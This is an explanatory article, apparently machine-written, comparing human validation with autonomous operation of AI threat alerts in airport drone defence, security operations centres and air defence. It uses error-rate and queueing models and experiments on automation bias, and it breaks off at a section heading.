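# Human validation versus autonomous operation of AI threat alerts in security

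## Where a person can stand between an alert and a response

An AI threat alert is a machine's report that something it has sensed may be a threat, such as a drone near a runway, a missile, an intruder in a computer network, a gun in a school corridor or the face of a wanted person. Organisations can handle these alerts in two broad ways. In human validation, a person confirms or cancels the alert before any response, while in autonomous operation the system sends a warning or acts by itself.

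A person who checks every alert can stop a mistaken response, but the drone or intruder keeps moving during the check. A system that responds at once avoids that delay, but it also carries out mistaken responses immediately. Airports and security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that monitor an organisation's computers and networks and handle the resulting alerts, both face this problem. In 2025, drones closed or disrupted airports in Copenhagen, Munich, Berlin and Brussels, according to the airports' association ACI.

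### From sensor to response

Most alerts go through the same stages. A sensor picks up a signal and software classifies it. If the result looks dangerous enough, the software raises an alert. A person may then validate the alert, and a response may follow.

A small racing drone flying at 80 kilometres an hour can reach an airport's runway less than four minutes after entering the protected zone 5 kilometres away, according to *Drone Incident Management at Aerodromes* (2021), a manual from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. Small drones are hard to detect. They usually carry no transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft to air traffic control, so they do not appear on controllers' displays. Pilots report most sightings. Where an airport has a dedicated detection system, its software must distinguish the drone from a bird or a helicopter before it alerts the tower.

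At this point EASA counts the event only as a suspected sighting. It becomes a "drone incident" once the airport, air traffic control and the police have verified that a drone without clearance is inside one of the threat zones around the airport. *Recommended Mitigation Efforts for Unmanned Aircraft System Threats at Airports* (2026), a United States paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, suggests that police officers could look for the drone with binoculars, night-vision goggles or thermal devices. Precautions can start before verification is complete. A map of the zones gives every suspected drone a starting threat level based on its position and heading, so a drone over the runway ranks differently from one beyond the perimeter fence.

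Next, the parties assess the threat more fully and then respond in ways they agreed in advance. Controllers can tell pilots about the drone, space aircraft further apart, switch runways, or stop giving clearances to land and take off. Bringing the drone down is a last resort for the police. The parties repeat the assessment whenever new information arrives, so validation at an airport continues until they are satisfied the threat has gone.

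Suppose an attacker has stolen an accountant's password and signs in at night from a country where the accountant has never worked. The sign-in service records the time, network address and device. Software compares these with the accountant's habits, finds the sign-in unusual and places an alert in the SOC's queue. An analyst then begins triage, the sorting of alerts into those to close, investigate or act on. The analyst checks whether the accountant is travelling or the company has just changed its remote-access provider, and may phone her to ask. If nothing explains the sign-in, the response is containment, which means ending the attacker's session, disabling the account and perhaps cutting the accountant's laptop off from the network to stop the intrusion from spreading.

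A stolen login is harder to validate than a drone, which a second observer can look up and see. The login exists only as records, and a careful attacker makes those records resemble the real user's. Cyber alerts also often pass through an extra automated stage. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, describe filters that suppress alerts that are very likely harmless before they reach an analyst's queue, so a person may never see them.

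### Three arrangements

With a human in the loop, the system sends a warning or takes an action only after a person approves it, so there is no response if the person does nothing. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches, and the response goes ahead unless that person stops it. In fully autonomous operation, no person approves or supervises the individual case.

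Military terminology makes similar distinctions. In the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention. The department classifies operator-supervised weapons as a subtype of autonomous weapons in which the operator can step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones, but says people routinely confuse the terms. The department's definitions exclude cyberspace capabilities and unarmed platforms, so they offer only an analogy for a system that locks accounts.

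Cybersecurity uses these terms more loosely. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) counts a human as in the loop wherever a person can veto the machine, even if the review comes later. That is reasonable for his purpose of challenging vendors' claims of full autonomy, but unhelpful for comparing speed, because it groups an analyst who must click "approve" with one who glances at a log of completed actions. He also reserves "autonomous" for systems that adapt to situations their designers did not foresee, and calls the rest automated. In his sense, a simple rule that disables any account after sign-ins from two continents within an hour is automated. If nobody approves or watches the individual case, the rule is still fully autonomous in the sense defined above, which depends on who decides, regardless of the software's sophistication.

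Supervision can also exist in name only. A person on the loop needs time to notice what the system is doing, understand it and reach the stop control. If the action finishes in two seconds, the person has little chance to interrupt it, and the system is in practice fully autonomous.

One system can use different levels of human control at different stages. A semi-autonomous weapon, as the Department of Defense defines it, may find and track potential targets, alert the operator to them, choose when to fire and guide the munition to its target, provided the operator decides which targets to engage. Similarly, a SOC might let software close the most routine alerts by itself, let it lock ordinary accounts while an analyst watches, and require human approval before it disconnects a hospital's server.

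The arrangement can also change while the machine stays the same. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", since the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. Yet in a 2023 interview that Just Security cites, the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final call to engage or abort. Determining which arrangement a product's users work under therefore requires knowing their operating procedures as well as the product's technical capabilities.

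### Warning and acting

A system that "responds by itself" may issue a warning, which gives people information, or take an action that changes something directly, such as closing a runway, jamming a drone's radio link, firing an interceptor or disabling an account. An organisation may reasonably automate the warning and keep a person in the loop for the action.

False warnings and false actions therefore do different kinds of harm. A false warning takes up a few minutes of a control room's attention and, if it happens often, erodes the operators' trust. A false action does harm directly, and that harm can be large even when nobody fires anything. EASA estimates the delay cost of a 30-minute runway closure at the ten largest European airports at between €325,000 and €514,000. A missing warning leaves everyone further along the chain with less time to respond, while a missing action lets the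 threat through even if people knew about it.

The line between warning and acting is not always clear. A pilot who hears that a drone is near the approach path has the authority to slow down or swerve, so a false warning can cause a real manoeuvre. Warnings to the public are even less harmless, because people told to take shelter from a missile act at once, and a correction reaches them only afterwards. Who receives a warning therefore matters as much as the fact that it is only a warning. Automatic dismissal deserves the same scrutiny, because a filter that closes a real alert has produced a miss, even though it takes no visible action.

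### Four measures for comparing them

A **false positive** is an alert or response where there was no threat. A **miss** is a real threat that the system did not detect, or that someone detected and wrongly dismissed. The two need to be considered together, because a detector that is switched off produces no false positives but misses every threat.

Published figures for false positives are often easy to misread because the false positive rate differs from the share of alerts that are false. The rate is the number of false alerts divided by the number of *harmless events*, while the share is the number of false alerts divided by *all alerts*. Suppose a detector examines 10,000 harmless events and 10 real attacks, catches every attack and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless events. Its false positive rate is 1%, yet 100 of its 110 alerts, or 91%, are false. Its precision, the share of alerts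 that are real threats, is 9%. The gap between the false positive rate and the share of false alerts widens as the base rate, the share of all observed events that are real threats, falls.

A comparison of human and machine error rates also has to use the same stage for both. Ndichu and colleagues define the false positive rate as the share of harmless alerts that the analyst labels malicious. If the analyst in the example wrongly confirms 5 of the 100 false alerts, the rate at validation is 5%. The rate is much lower at the response stage, because the organisation responds wrongly to only 5 harmless events in 10,000.

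Any such count depends on knowing which events were real threats. In a test, the organisers know because they flew the drone or planted the intrusion. In daily operation, the operators may never find out. EASA points out that people often cannot reliably confirm a drone sighting, and unverified sightings are recorded as occurrences without safety impact. Counting all of these as false alerts would overstate the error, while leaving them out would understate it.

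**Latency** is the time from first detection to response. It means little unless compared with the time budget, which is the time available before a response comes too late. The racing drone allows 225 seconds if the sensor first detects it at 5 kilometres, but only 90 seconds at 2 kilometres, and classification, validation and response must all fit within that budget. A better sensor can therefore give a person more time to think. Timestamps at every stage show how long each one takes. The share of cases finished within the budget is more informative than the average latency, because a team with a good average can still respond too late to an attack that matters.

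**Contextual judgement** is the use of knowledge that the sensors do not have, such as flight plans, planned maintenance or the political situation. At Memphis International Airport, for example, FedEx has flown drones since 2023 to inspect aircraft and watch the perimeter fence, according to the United States paper, and builders fly them over construction sites at many airports. Correctly detecting a drone in such a place does not establish that it is a threat. Intent is harder to judge, because the person flying an unauthorised drone may be ignorant of the rules, a reckless plane-spotter, a protester or a terrorist. EASA notes that the motive is mostly unknown at the start and may stay unclear after the incident is over.

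A tester can measure contextual judgement by holding the sensor data constant, changing the background facts, and counting how often the person or the machine changes the decision correctly. Software can also use context that has been written down, such as the list of authorised drones that the US paper recommends keeping ("white-listing"). The person's advantage is therefore limited to context that nobody thought to write down in advance, and the amount of such context will vary a good deal between an airport and an office network.

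**Scalability** is how well performance holds up as the number of simultaneous alerts grows. The natural test is to raise the alert rate and see how performance changes. Ndichu and colleagues supply two useful measures: the uninvestigated rate, which is the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, and the drop in analysts' accuracy between the start of a shift and a later point. Airports can rehearse for many simultaneous alerts too. *Template for drone incident tabletop exercise*, by the DINOS working group at the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, includes scenarios with several drones in different places at once. Software handles high volume far more easily than analysts do, but a flaw in it repeats across every similar case, whereas tired analysts would make different mistakes.

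### When time is short and the stakes are political

A setting is time-critical when the time budget is close to, or shorter than, the time a person needs to validate an alert. No fixed number of seconds defines it, because four minutes may be enough for an officer who already has the drone in view but far too short for one who must first phone three other agencies. The number of threats can also create time pressure. The Department of Defense exempts certain supervised defensive weapons from an extra senior review when they protect crewed bases and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks". In a saturation attack, each missile might leave enough time for a decision, but there are too many for the people available.

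A setting is politically sensitive when a wrong response would do damage beyond the immediate scene. The damage may be irreversible, as when a crew shoots down an airliner. It may also affect a foreign state or an ally, whose government will want an explanation and may retaliate. A false public warning can cause alarm and make people slower to believe the next one. Disputed authority also commonly makes a setting sensitive. DINOS WG lists the bodies that might share in a decision to close an airport or its airspace, among them the air traffic provider, the airport operator, two police forces, the civil aviation authority and the military. In some countries, according to EASA, controllers can halt runway operations but only the police can lift the halt, so automating the decision to halt would not automate the decision to resume.

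The choice between a machine and a person is difficult when there is little time to respond and an error would be politically dangerous. The short time favours the machine, while the political risk favours a person who can answer for the decision.

### People make errors too, and how anyone would know

Putting a person between the alert and the response adds that person's errors to the machine's. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, leads reviewers to approve false alerts or to pass over real threats that the machine classified as harmless. Reviewers can also reject advice that is right, a tendency called algorithm aversion, which turns correct alerts into misses.

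Several kinds of evidence bear on this question. Mathematical models derive results from assumed error rates and arrival times, and are only as good as those assumptions. Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause, for example by giving some participants a reliable machine and others a faulty one, but participants know that their mistakes will have no real consequences. Controlled tests are closer to working conditions because they give professionals real tools and planted attacks. Field records cover real threats at their real frequency, but they usually lack a comparison group and often come from an organisation with a product or reputation to protect. Investigations reconstruct a failure minute by minute, but people rarely investigate an alert that an operator correctly cancelled, so investigations don't show how often validation works. Surveys record what practitioners want and rules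 set out what authorities permit, but neither measures performance.

Ndichu and colleagues grade cyber research by setting. Peer-reviewed trials with analysts in working SOCs rank above public benchmarks and simulations with explicit threat scenarios, which rank above studies on limited or synthetic data. They mark production evidence from vendors and preprints separately. The grades describe how close a study came to real operating conditions, so a well-designed benchmark study can still be better science than a careless field trial.

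## What error-rate and waiting-time models predict

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) examined how accurate a detector must be for most of its alerts to be real when attacks are rare. He imagined a small office network with 1,000,000 log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion leaving traces in about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of which are attacks.

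Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives the precision of the alerts. It is easiest to use with odds, the ratio of real cases to false ones:

odds that an alert is real = odds that any event is an attack × (detection rate ÷ false positive rate)

Suppose a detector screens about 100,000 harmless events and two attacks a day, and catches both attacks. If it wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 harmless events, it raises about one false alert a day, and its precision (the share of alerts that are real attacks) is about 66%. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, it raises 100 false alerts a day and precision drops to about 2%. The detection rate matters far less. A detector that catches only 70% of attacks still has a precision of 58% if it wrongly flags 1 harmless event in 100,000.

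Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests. Several detectors had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. At those rates, between one in ten and one in a thousand alerts in his network would have been real. Those detectors are long obsolete, but the arithmetic applies to any detector. He also expected the base rate to fall over time, because faster computers would produce more records while attacks would not increase as quickly.

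A low base rate is a problem for both arrangements. At 2% precision, a system that acts on every alert takes about 50 wrong actions for each right one. A person who must confirm every alert spends almost the whole day on harmless events, and Axelsson expected that person to start ignoring the alerts. He had no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, which he took to suggest that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false.

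### Reviewing alerts with limited staff

*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) models what a reviewer adds. In its example, one detector monitors an organisation's network traffic, another its individual computers and a third its industrial control equipment. The system raises an alert if any of them flags an event. Each detector flags 5% of harmless events, so if their errors are independent, the system's false positive rate is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. Together they catch 98.4% of attacks.

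Call these two rates F and D. Reviewers have time for only a share p of the alerts. When they review a real alert, they confirm it with probability d, and when they review a false one, they wrongly confirm it with probability f. The system acts by itself on every alert they do not reach. A detected attack therefore meets a response either because a reviewer confirmed the alert or because nobody reviewed it, and the same goes for a false alert:

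final detection rate = D × [p × d + (1 − p)]

final false positive rate = F × [p × f + (1 − p)]

Aljumaily and colleagues set d at 0.90 and f at 0.05, and assume that 2% of events are attacks. They chose these values for illustration, and only experiments can show how accurate real reviewers are. Of 10,000 events, 200 are then attacks and 9,800 are harmless. The detectors raise about 197 real alerts and 1,401 false ones, so their precision is 12%.

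| Arrangement | Attacks stopped | Attacks missed | False actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every alert | 197 | 3 | 1,401 |
| Review a quarter, act on the rest | 192 | 8 | 1,069 |
| Review a quarter, do nothing about the rest | 44 | 156 | 18 |
| Review every alert | 177 | 23 | 70 |

Full review cuts false actions by 95% but lets 20 more attacks through, because the reviewer wrongly dismisses one real alert in ten. At an assumed five minutes per alert, reviewing all 1,598 alerts takes 133 hours. The middle rows of the table show the options for staff who can manage only a quarter of that. One option, "Do nothing about the rest", misses more than three-quarters of the attacks. It is not part of the published model, but a strict human-in-the-loop rule has the same effect when there are more alerts than reviewers can check.

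Whether full review is better than acting on every alert depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed a general test: multiply the probability of each outcome by the good or harm it does, add up the results for the person and for the machine, and choose the one with the better total. Here, review avoids 1,331 false actions and adds 19.7 misses, so it is better unless a miss does more than about 68 times (1,331 / 19.7) as much harm as a false action.

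The same number comes from a formula that makes its causes easier to see:

break-even cost ratio = false alerts per real alert × (share of false alerts the reviewer stops ÷ share of real alerts the reviewer loses)

With these values, the break-even ratio is 7.12 × (0.95 ÷ 0.10), or 68. It depends heavily on the base rate, rising to about 1,380 if only one event in 1,000 is an attack and falling to 5.5 if one in five is. Even with the same detector and reviewer, human validation could therefore be the better choice at an airport in peacetime and automatic action the better choice in a city under bombardment.

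The calculation treats the reviewer's time as free. If each review costs a tenth as much as a false action, the break-even ratio drops from 68 to about 60. If a review costs more than about 83% of a false action, full review is worse than automatic action, however much a miss costs. That could happen with very mild actions, such as asking a user to re-enter a password.

Aljumaily and colleagues' two equations do not support their conclusion that an intermediate amount of review is best. Both equations are linear in p, so each additional alert picked for review brings the same expected gain or loss. If review is worthwhile, the organisation should review as many alerts as its staff can handle, and otherwise it should review none. For an intermediate amount to be best, the model would need something else, such as a way to tell doubtful alerts from obvious ones.

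### Relaxing the assumptions

The model picks alerts for review at random. Most detectors give each alert a score, however, and a SOC can use it. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, set out the threshold for choosing between escalating an alert and closing it. Closing an alert risks a miss, and escalating it risks a false alarm. Escalation has the lower expected cost once the probability that the alert is real exceeds this value:

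threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%. The common cut-off of 50% is right only when the two errors are equally bad. The threshold also depends on calibrated scores, meaning that about 9% of alerts scored at 9% are real. Raw scores from machine-learning models are often poorly calibrated, so Chowdhury and Tanvir correct them first.

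The same reasoning applies to a choice between closing an alert, sending it to a person and acting at once. With the reviewer from the worked example, the same ten-to-one cost ratio and free review, closing has the lowest expected cost for alerts with less than a 0.6% chance of being real, review does from there to 49%, and immediate action does above 49%. If the scores are good, reviewing some alerts is therefore better than reviewing all or none, because review lowers the expected cost only for alerts in the middle range.

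The best order for reviewing alerts depends on what happens to those left unreviewed. Aljumaily and colleagues suggest starting with the highest scores and expect this to improve their results. That order makes sense when unreviewed alerts get no response, but in their model the system acts on them. Reviewing the most likely attacks first would therefore give reviewers more chances to dismiss real alerts by mistake and would leave more actions on false alerts in place. Reviewers in that system should start with the alerts most likely to be false.

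A reviewer's accuracy is also unlikely to stay fixed as the workload grows. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on human review of AI output where errors are expensive, says that the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. It cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners whose promotion leaves them fewer hours per application search less and grant more patents, which are less valid on average. If haste made the reviewer in the example confirm half of the false alerts instead of 5%, the break-even ratio would fall from 68 to 36. If it made the reviewer lose 20% of real alerts instead of 10%, the ratio would fall to 34. Overload therefore shifts the balance towards automatic action. Better training or fewer alerts can shift it back, and a reviewer who lost only 1% of real alerts would raise the ratio to about 680.

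A backlog can lead even diligent, rested workers to skip checks. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model office workers who check AI-written drafts while other work piles up. Each minute of checking delays everything else in the queue, so a sensible worker checks only drafts whose risk of error exceeds a threshold, which rises with congestion. In one of their worked cases, risky drafts become more common and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%, so workers stop checking drafts whose risk falls between those levels. SOC analysts would face the same pressure during a large attack.

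Another assumption is that the reviewer's errors are independent of the machine's, so that a case the software gets wrong is no harder for a person than any other. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) contradicts this with results from 801 untrained volunteers who compared pairs of similar-looking strangers. The volunteers wrongly accepted as the same person under 10% of the pairs that software would match only at a loose security setting, but over 20% of those it would match even at a strict one. Raising f to 20% in the worked example increases the false actions after full review from 70 to 280 and lowers the break-even ratio to 57. Shared errors therefore weaken the case for review, although only modestly with these numbers.

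The detectors may share errors too. If all three flagged the same harmless events, the system's false positive rate would be 5% instead of 14.3%. Review would have fewer false actions to prevent, and the break-even ratio would fall to about 24. If all three missed the same attack, there would be no alert, so neither a reviewer nor an automatic response could act.

Finally, the model assumes that automatic action always works. Relaxing this assumption favours human review, as Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge. If unattended responses worked only 90% of the time while those a person approved always worked, the two arrangements would stop the same 177 attacks, and review would have far fewer false actions. However, an analyst who clicks "approve" often sets off the same software that would otherwise have run automatically, so a fault in that software harms both arrangements. Only failures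 that a person would have noticed or repaired count against automation. An attacker might also trigger the rule on purpose, for example to make the system lock out the organisation's own staff.

### How much time a person has

These equations leave out delay, but a correct confirmation that comes too late is still a miss. If a quarter of the reviewer's confirmed responses came too late, full review would stop 133 attacks instead of 177, and the break-even ratio would fall from 68 to about 21.

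The figures here and in the drone queues below are illustrative. A drone first detected 2 kilometres from its target and approaching at 50 metres a second arrives in 40 seconds. If the software takes 5 seconds to classify the drone and an interceptor takes 10 seconds to reach it, the operator has 25 seconds to decide. That falls to 15 seconds if the defenders must stop the drone at least 500 metres from its target to keep the explosion or debris away from people.

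Earlier detection would help, but radars often pick up small, low-flying drones only at short range, Watling and Bronk write in *Protecting the Force from Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2024), a study from the British defence institute RUSI. They add that adjusting a traditional air-defence radar to show slow drones fills the display with false returns. Trying to give operators more warning can therefore also give them more alerts to check.

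Cameras have a similar limit, because they detect small objects later than large ones. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) describes a camera system that helps drones avoid colliding with other aircraft. The system reliably detects a six-rotor drone at 287 metres and a larger vertical take-off aircraft at 525 metres. In a head-on approach, these ranges leave at most 14.4 and 13.1 seconds before a collision. The larger aircraft is detected from almost twice as far away, but the gap closes twice as fast, so there is no extra time to respond. Stopping an attacker is a different task from avoiding a collision, but the available time is calculated the same way, by dividing detection range by closing speed.

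### When alerts arrive together

Now suppose 20 drones arrive at once and one operator needs 15 seconds for each decision. The operator makes the first decision at 15 seconds, the second at 30, and the last at 300. Only the first falls within the 25 seconds available, and the last drone would have reached its target more than four minutes before the operator got to it.

The defenders would need 20 operators to handle the drones one at a time, because each operator would have time for only one decision. Detecting the drones at 4 kilometres instead of 2 would leave 65 seconds, enough for four decisions each, so five operators would be enough. Cutting each decision from 15 seconds to 5 would reduce the number to four, even with detection at 2 kilometres. A single operator could also approve the whole group in one decision, but that approval would also cover any friendly aircraft flying among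 the drones.

*Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) presents software, trained entirely in simulation, that ranks incoming drones by the danger they pose to sensitive areas, so that a human operator or an automatic controller can deal with the most dangerous first. Ranking helps the operator choose which drones to decide on, but the operator still has time for only one of the 20.

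Attacks can also come as a steady stream. Military analysts model this as a queue of impatient customers, where a target that nobody intercepts in time is a customer who leaves without service. *Queuing with Impatient Customers and Ordered Service* (Barrer, 1957), written at a weapons evaluation group in Washington, studies such queues. *Queueing Theory with Reneging* (Bocquet, 2005), written for the Australian defence research organisation, collects the formulas.

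Suppose one drone arrives every 10 seconds on average, at random intervals. Decisions take 15 seconds on average, and an operator must become free within 10 seconds of each drone's arrival. By Bocquet's formula for a fixed waiting limit, one operator starts a decision in time for 51% of the drones, two operators for 82% and three for 95%. Two operators can make an average of 12 decisions in 90 seconds, while an average of only nine drones arrive, yet nearly a fifth of the drones go unexamined. This happens because random arrivals tend to bunch, and time the operators spend idle during a lull does not help them when several drones appear together.

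Under severe overload, the share of drones that get a decision approaches the number of operators divided by the number of drones that arrive during one average decision. If 20 drones arrive in that time, four operators would examine about a fifth of them. The other four-fifths get through if the system has a human in the loop, whereas a system with a human on the loop engages them unsupervised.

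Alerts in a SOC usually wait instead of disappearing. Bartolucci and Vivo use a standard formula for the average wait:

average wait = (workload ÷ spare capacity) × variability factor × average handling time

If alerts take five minutes to handle on average, with a typical irregular mix of short and long tasks, a team working at 80% of its capacity leaves each alert waiting an average of 20 minutes. At 95% the average wait is 95 minutes, and at 100% the backlog grows without limit. A modest rise in alerts can therefore cause much longer waits. Whether 95 minutes is too long depends on how quickly intruders spread, which only field records can show.

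A tool that reduces the average time per task doesn't always shorten the wait. In one example from Bartolucci and Vivo, AI assistance cuts the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51. Most tasks take half an hour, but a few contain errors that the reviewer misses, and these return later as long repair jobs that delay the tasks queued behind them. When fewer than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, the average wait is longer with the AI than without it. A SOC that tests an AI assistant should therefore record the average minutes saved, the longest cases and any later clean-up.

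### Choosing an arrangement

Together, the models imply a rule that an organisation can apply separately to each kind of response. The organisation first compares the time a person would have to decide, from classification until the response must start, with the time a decision takes. The decision time includes the wait in the queue at the largest number of simultaneous alerts the organisation expects to face.

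If the person can decide in time, whether to wait depends on how harmful a missed threat would be compared with a false action. A false action does less harm if it can be reversed. Suppose that missing an intruder is 100 times as harmful as locking an innocent user's account for ten minutes. With the reviewer from the worked example, acting at once is better than waiting for review whenever the alert has more than about a 9% chance of being real. Now suppose that mistakenly shooting down an aircraft is ten times as harmful as letting an attacker through. Firing at once would then be better only if the alert had at least a 99% chance of being real.

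If no person can decide in time, the choice is between automatic action and no action, and Chowdhury and Tanvir's threshold applies. That threshold is about 1% for the account lock and 91% for the aircraft. Lack of time therefore lowers the certainty needed for automatic fire from 99% to 91%, but it does not justify firing on a doubtful alert.

An organisation can often avoid this choice by automating a reversible step that gives a person more time, such as suspending an account or holding aircraft on the ground. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, reproduces a ten-level scale of automation that includes a level where a person has a limited time to veto an action before the machine carries it out. He also argues that control should move between people and machines as conditions change. A defence unit could, for example, require approval for each interception on a quiet night, but intercept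 unless an operator vetoes it when there are more drones than its operators can handle. Commanders would need to set the switching point in advance, because an operator facing 20 drones has no time to decide when to switch.

Waiting can also improve the evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* models how long a defender should wait before acting on an intrusion signal. Acting on every signal is expensive when few users are attackers, while ignoring signals makes the detector useless. In the paper's simulations, a simple waiting rule does better than acting after a fixed number of signals. A short wait can help by allowing time for a second alert. In the worked example, one alert has a 12% chance of being real, but a second from an equally good and independent system would raise that to 49%. However, waiting also gives the intruder more time to spread.

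Political sensitivity is harder to fit into such a rule. Expected-cost calculations treat many small errors as equal to one large error if their total costs match, but no government would regard shooting down an ally's aircraft as equivalent to some number of locked accounts. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. One option is to set a maximum acceptable probability for the worst outcome and rule out any arrangement that exceeds it, however well it performs on average. For less extreme errors, officials who disagree about exactly how bad each error is may still agree on an arrangement, because they only need to decide whether a miss is more or less than 68 times as bad as a false action, or whatever their own system's break-even ratio is.

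## Laboratory experiments on people who check a machine's threat call

The worked example above uses an imaginary reviewer who stops 95% of false alerts but also dismisses 10% of real ones. Experiments can show how realistic that is. Researchers typically ask people to identify something, give them advice from a machine that is sometimes wrong, and count how often they catch its mistakes. The results vary widely. In one experiment, future army officers rejected more than 90% of the wrong advice. In another, students changed their answer more than half the time when a robot contradicted them at random.

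### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a military threat alert. In May 2025 it tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. Everyone in the comparison group was aged 25 or under and had some university education.

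Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether it was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right. They also told participants either that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained or that it was still being tested.

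Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against a picture guide. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Cadets failed to follow correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%.

All four percentages are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong. The advice was wrong in about half of those rounds, so a regression on just the 870 rounds with wrong advice gave figures about twice as high, at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The regression also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes to it.

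Even these figures include rounds in which the advice changed nothing, because with only two possible answers, wrong advice contradicts only people who were already right. In practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%, hardly better than guessing. If they did equally well in the easier rounds, wrong advice overturned a correct answer about one time in ten among cadets and one time in three among the public. This estimate is rough because the practice rounds had no time limit.

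| Followed wrong AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 20 of 516 | 143 of 1,592 |
| Share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Share of rounds where wrong advice contradicted a correct answer (rough estimate) | 10% | 35% |

The figures for rejecting correct advice are less informative because they seem to include people who already had the right answer and so had no reason to switch. About 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds would have contained correct advice, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 of them, or 89%, as algorithm aversion. Yet cadets who were right 77% of the time during practice must usually have agreed with correct advice already. The counts therefore do not establish the researchers' conclusion that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The researchers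 do acknowledge that participants who kept their answer may have been confident in it rather than distrustful of the machine.

The difference between cadets and the public in following wrong advice is more solid, but its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped the cadets, but accept that they cannot prove it. Cadets did know more about AI, but in the regression neither that knowledge nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice. The cadets all attended a single American academy, and 72% of them were men, compared with 43% of the public. The surveys were also three years apart, which the researchers argue matters little because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. That may be true of people's ability to do the task, but their willingness to trust an AI could well have changed between 2022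 and 2025.

Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when it had not, while the public barely distinguished between the two.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 members of the public, all adults. In the full sample, people who knew the least about AI changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge leads to overconfidence in AI. If so, a short introductory course could make operators rely on a machine more before they became better at judging it. However, these percentages count all changes of answer, including those that corrected a mistake. People who had done well during practice also switched less, which is sensible when the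 adviser's accuracy is unknown.

### A robot that disagrees at random

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had earlier found much greater deference. In their first experiment, 135 students took part in a simulated drone mission. At each of 12 destinations, they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to remember which it had carried. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, and the student answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random, so it disagreed with the student half the time regardless of the right answer.

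When the robot disagreed, students reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases. Their first answers were 72.1% accurate, but accuracy fell to 53.8% after a disagreement. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen.

The second experiment tested 423 people online to see whether the robot's human manner was what made people change their answers. Participants dealt with the same humanoid, a talking machine that did not look human, or a machine that showed its verdict in a text box. Overall, people reversed their identification in 67.3% of disagreements, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. People who saw the text box still changed 65.1% of answers, which is relevant to real alert systems because they look much more like a text box than a humanoid.

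Participants were more likely to keep their first answer when the machine disagreed if they felt confident or if that answer was correct. They were also less willing to reclassify civilians as enemies than enemies as civilians. Holbrook and colleagues infer that people may resist bad advice to do harm more than bad advice to refrain from it. If so, a faulty machine in air defence might cause more missed threats than mistaken shootdowns, though a crew that fears an incoming missile could be more willing to follow bad advice to fire.

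It is also debatable how irrational the deference was. In the second experiment, people rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and they never learned whether either of them had been right. Someone who is right 72% of the time should follow an adviser they believe is right more often. The only clue that the robot was unreliable was how often it disagreed with them. A perfect robot would have contradicted a typical student in three or four of the 12 trials, while the robot that answered at random did so in six, and few people would notice the difference. Reviewers who cannot check the evidence and never hear how earlier cases turned out are unlikely to discover that a machine is broken.

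### Why the results differ

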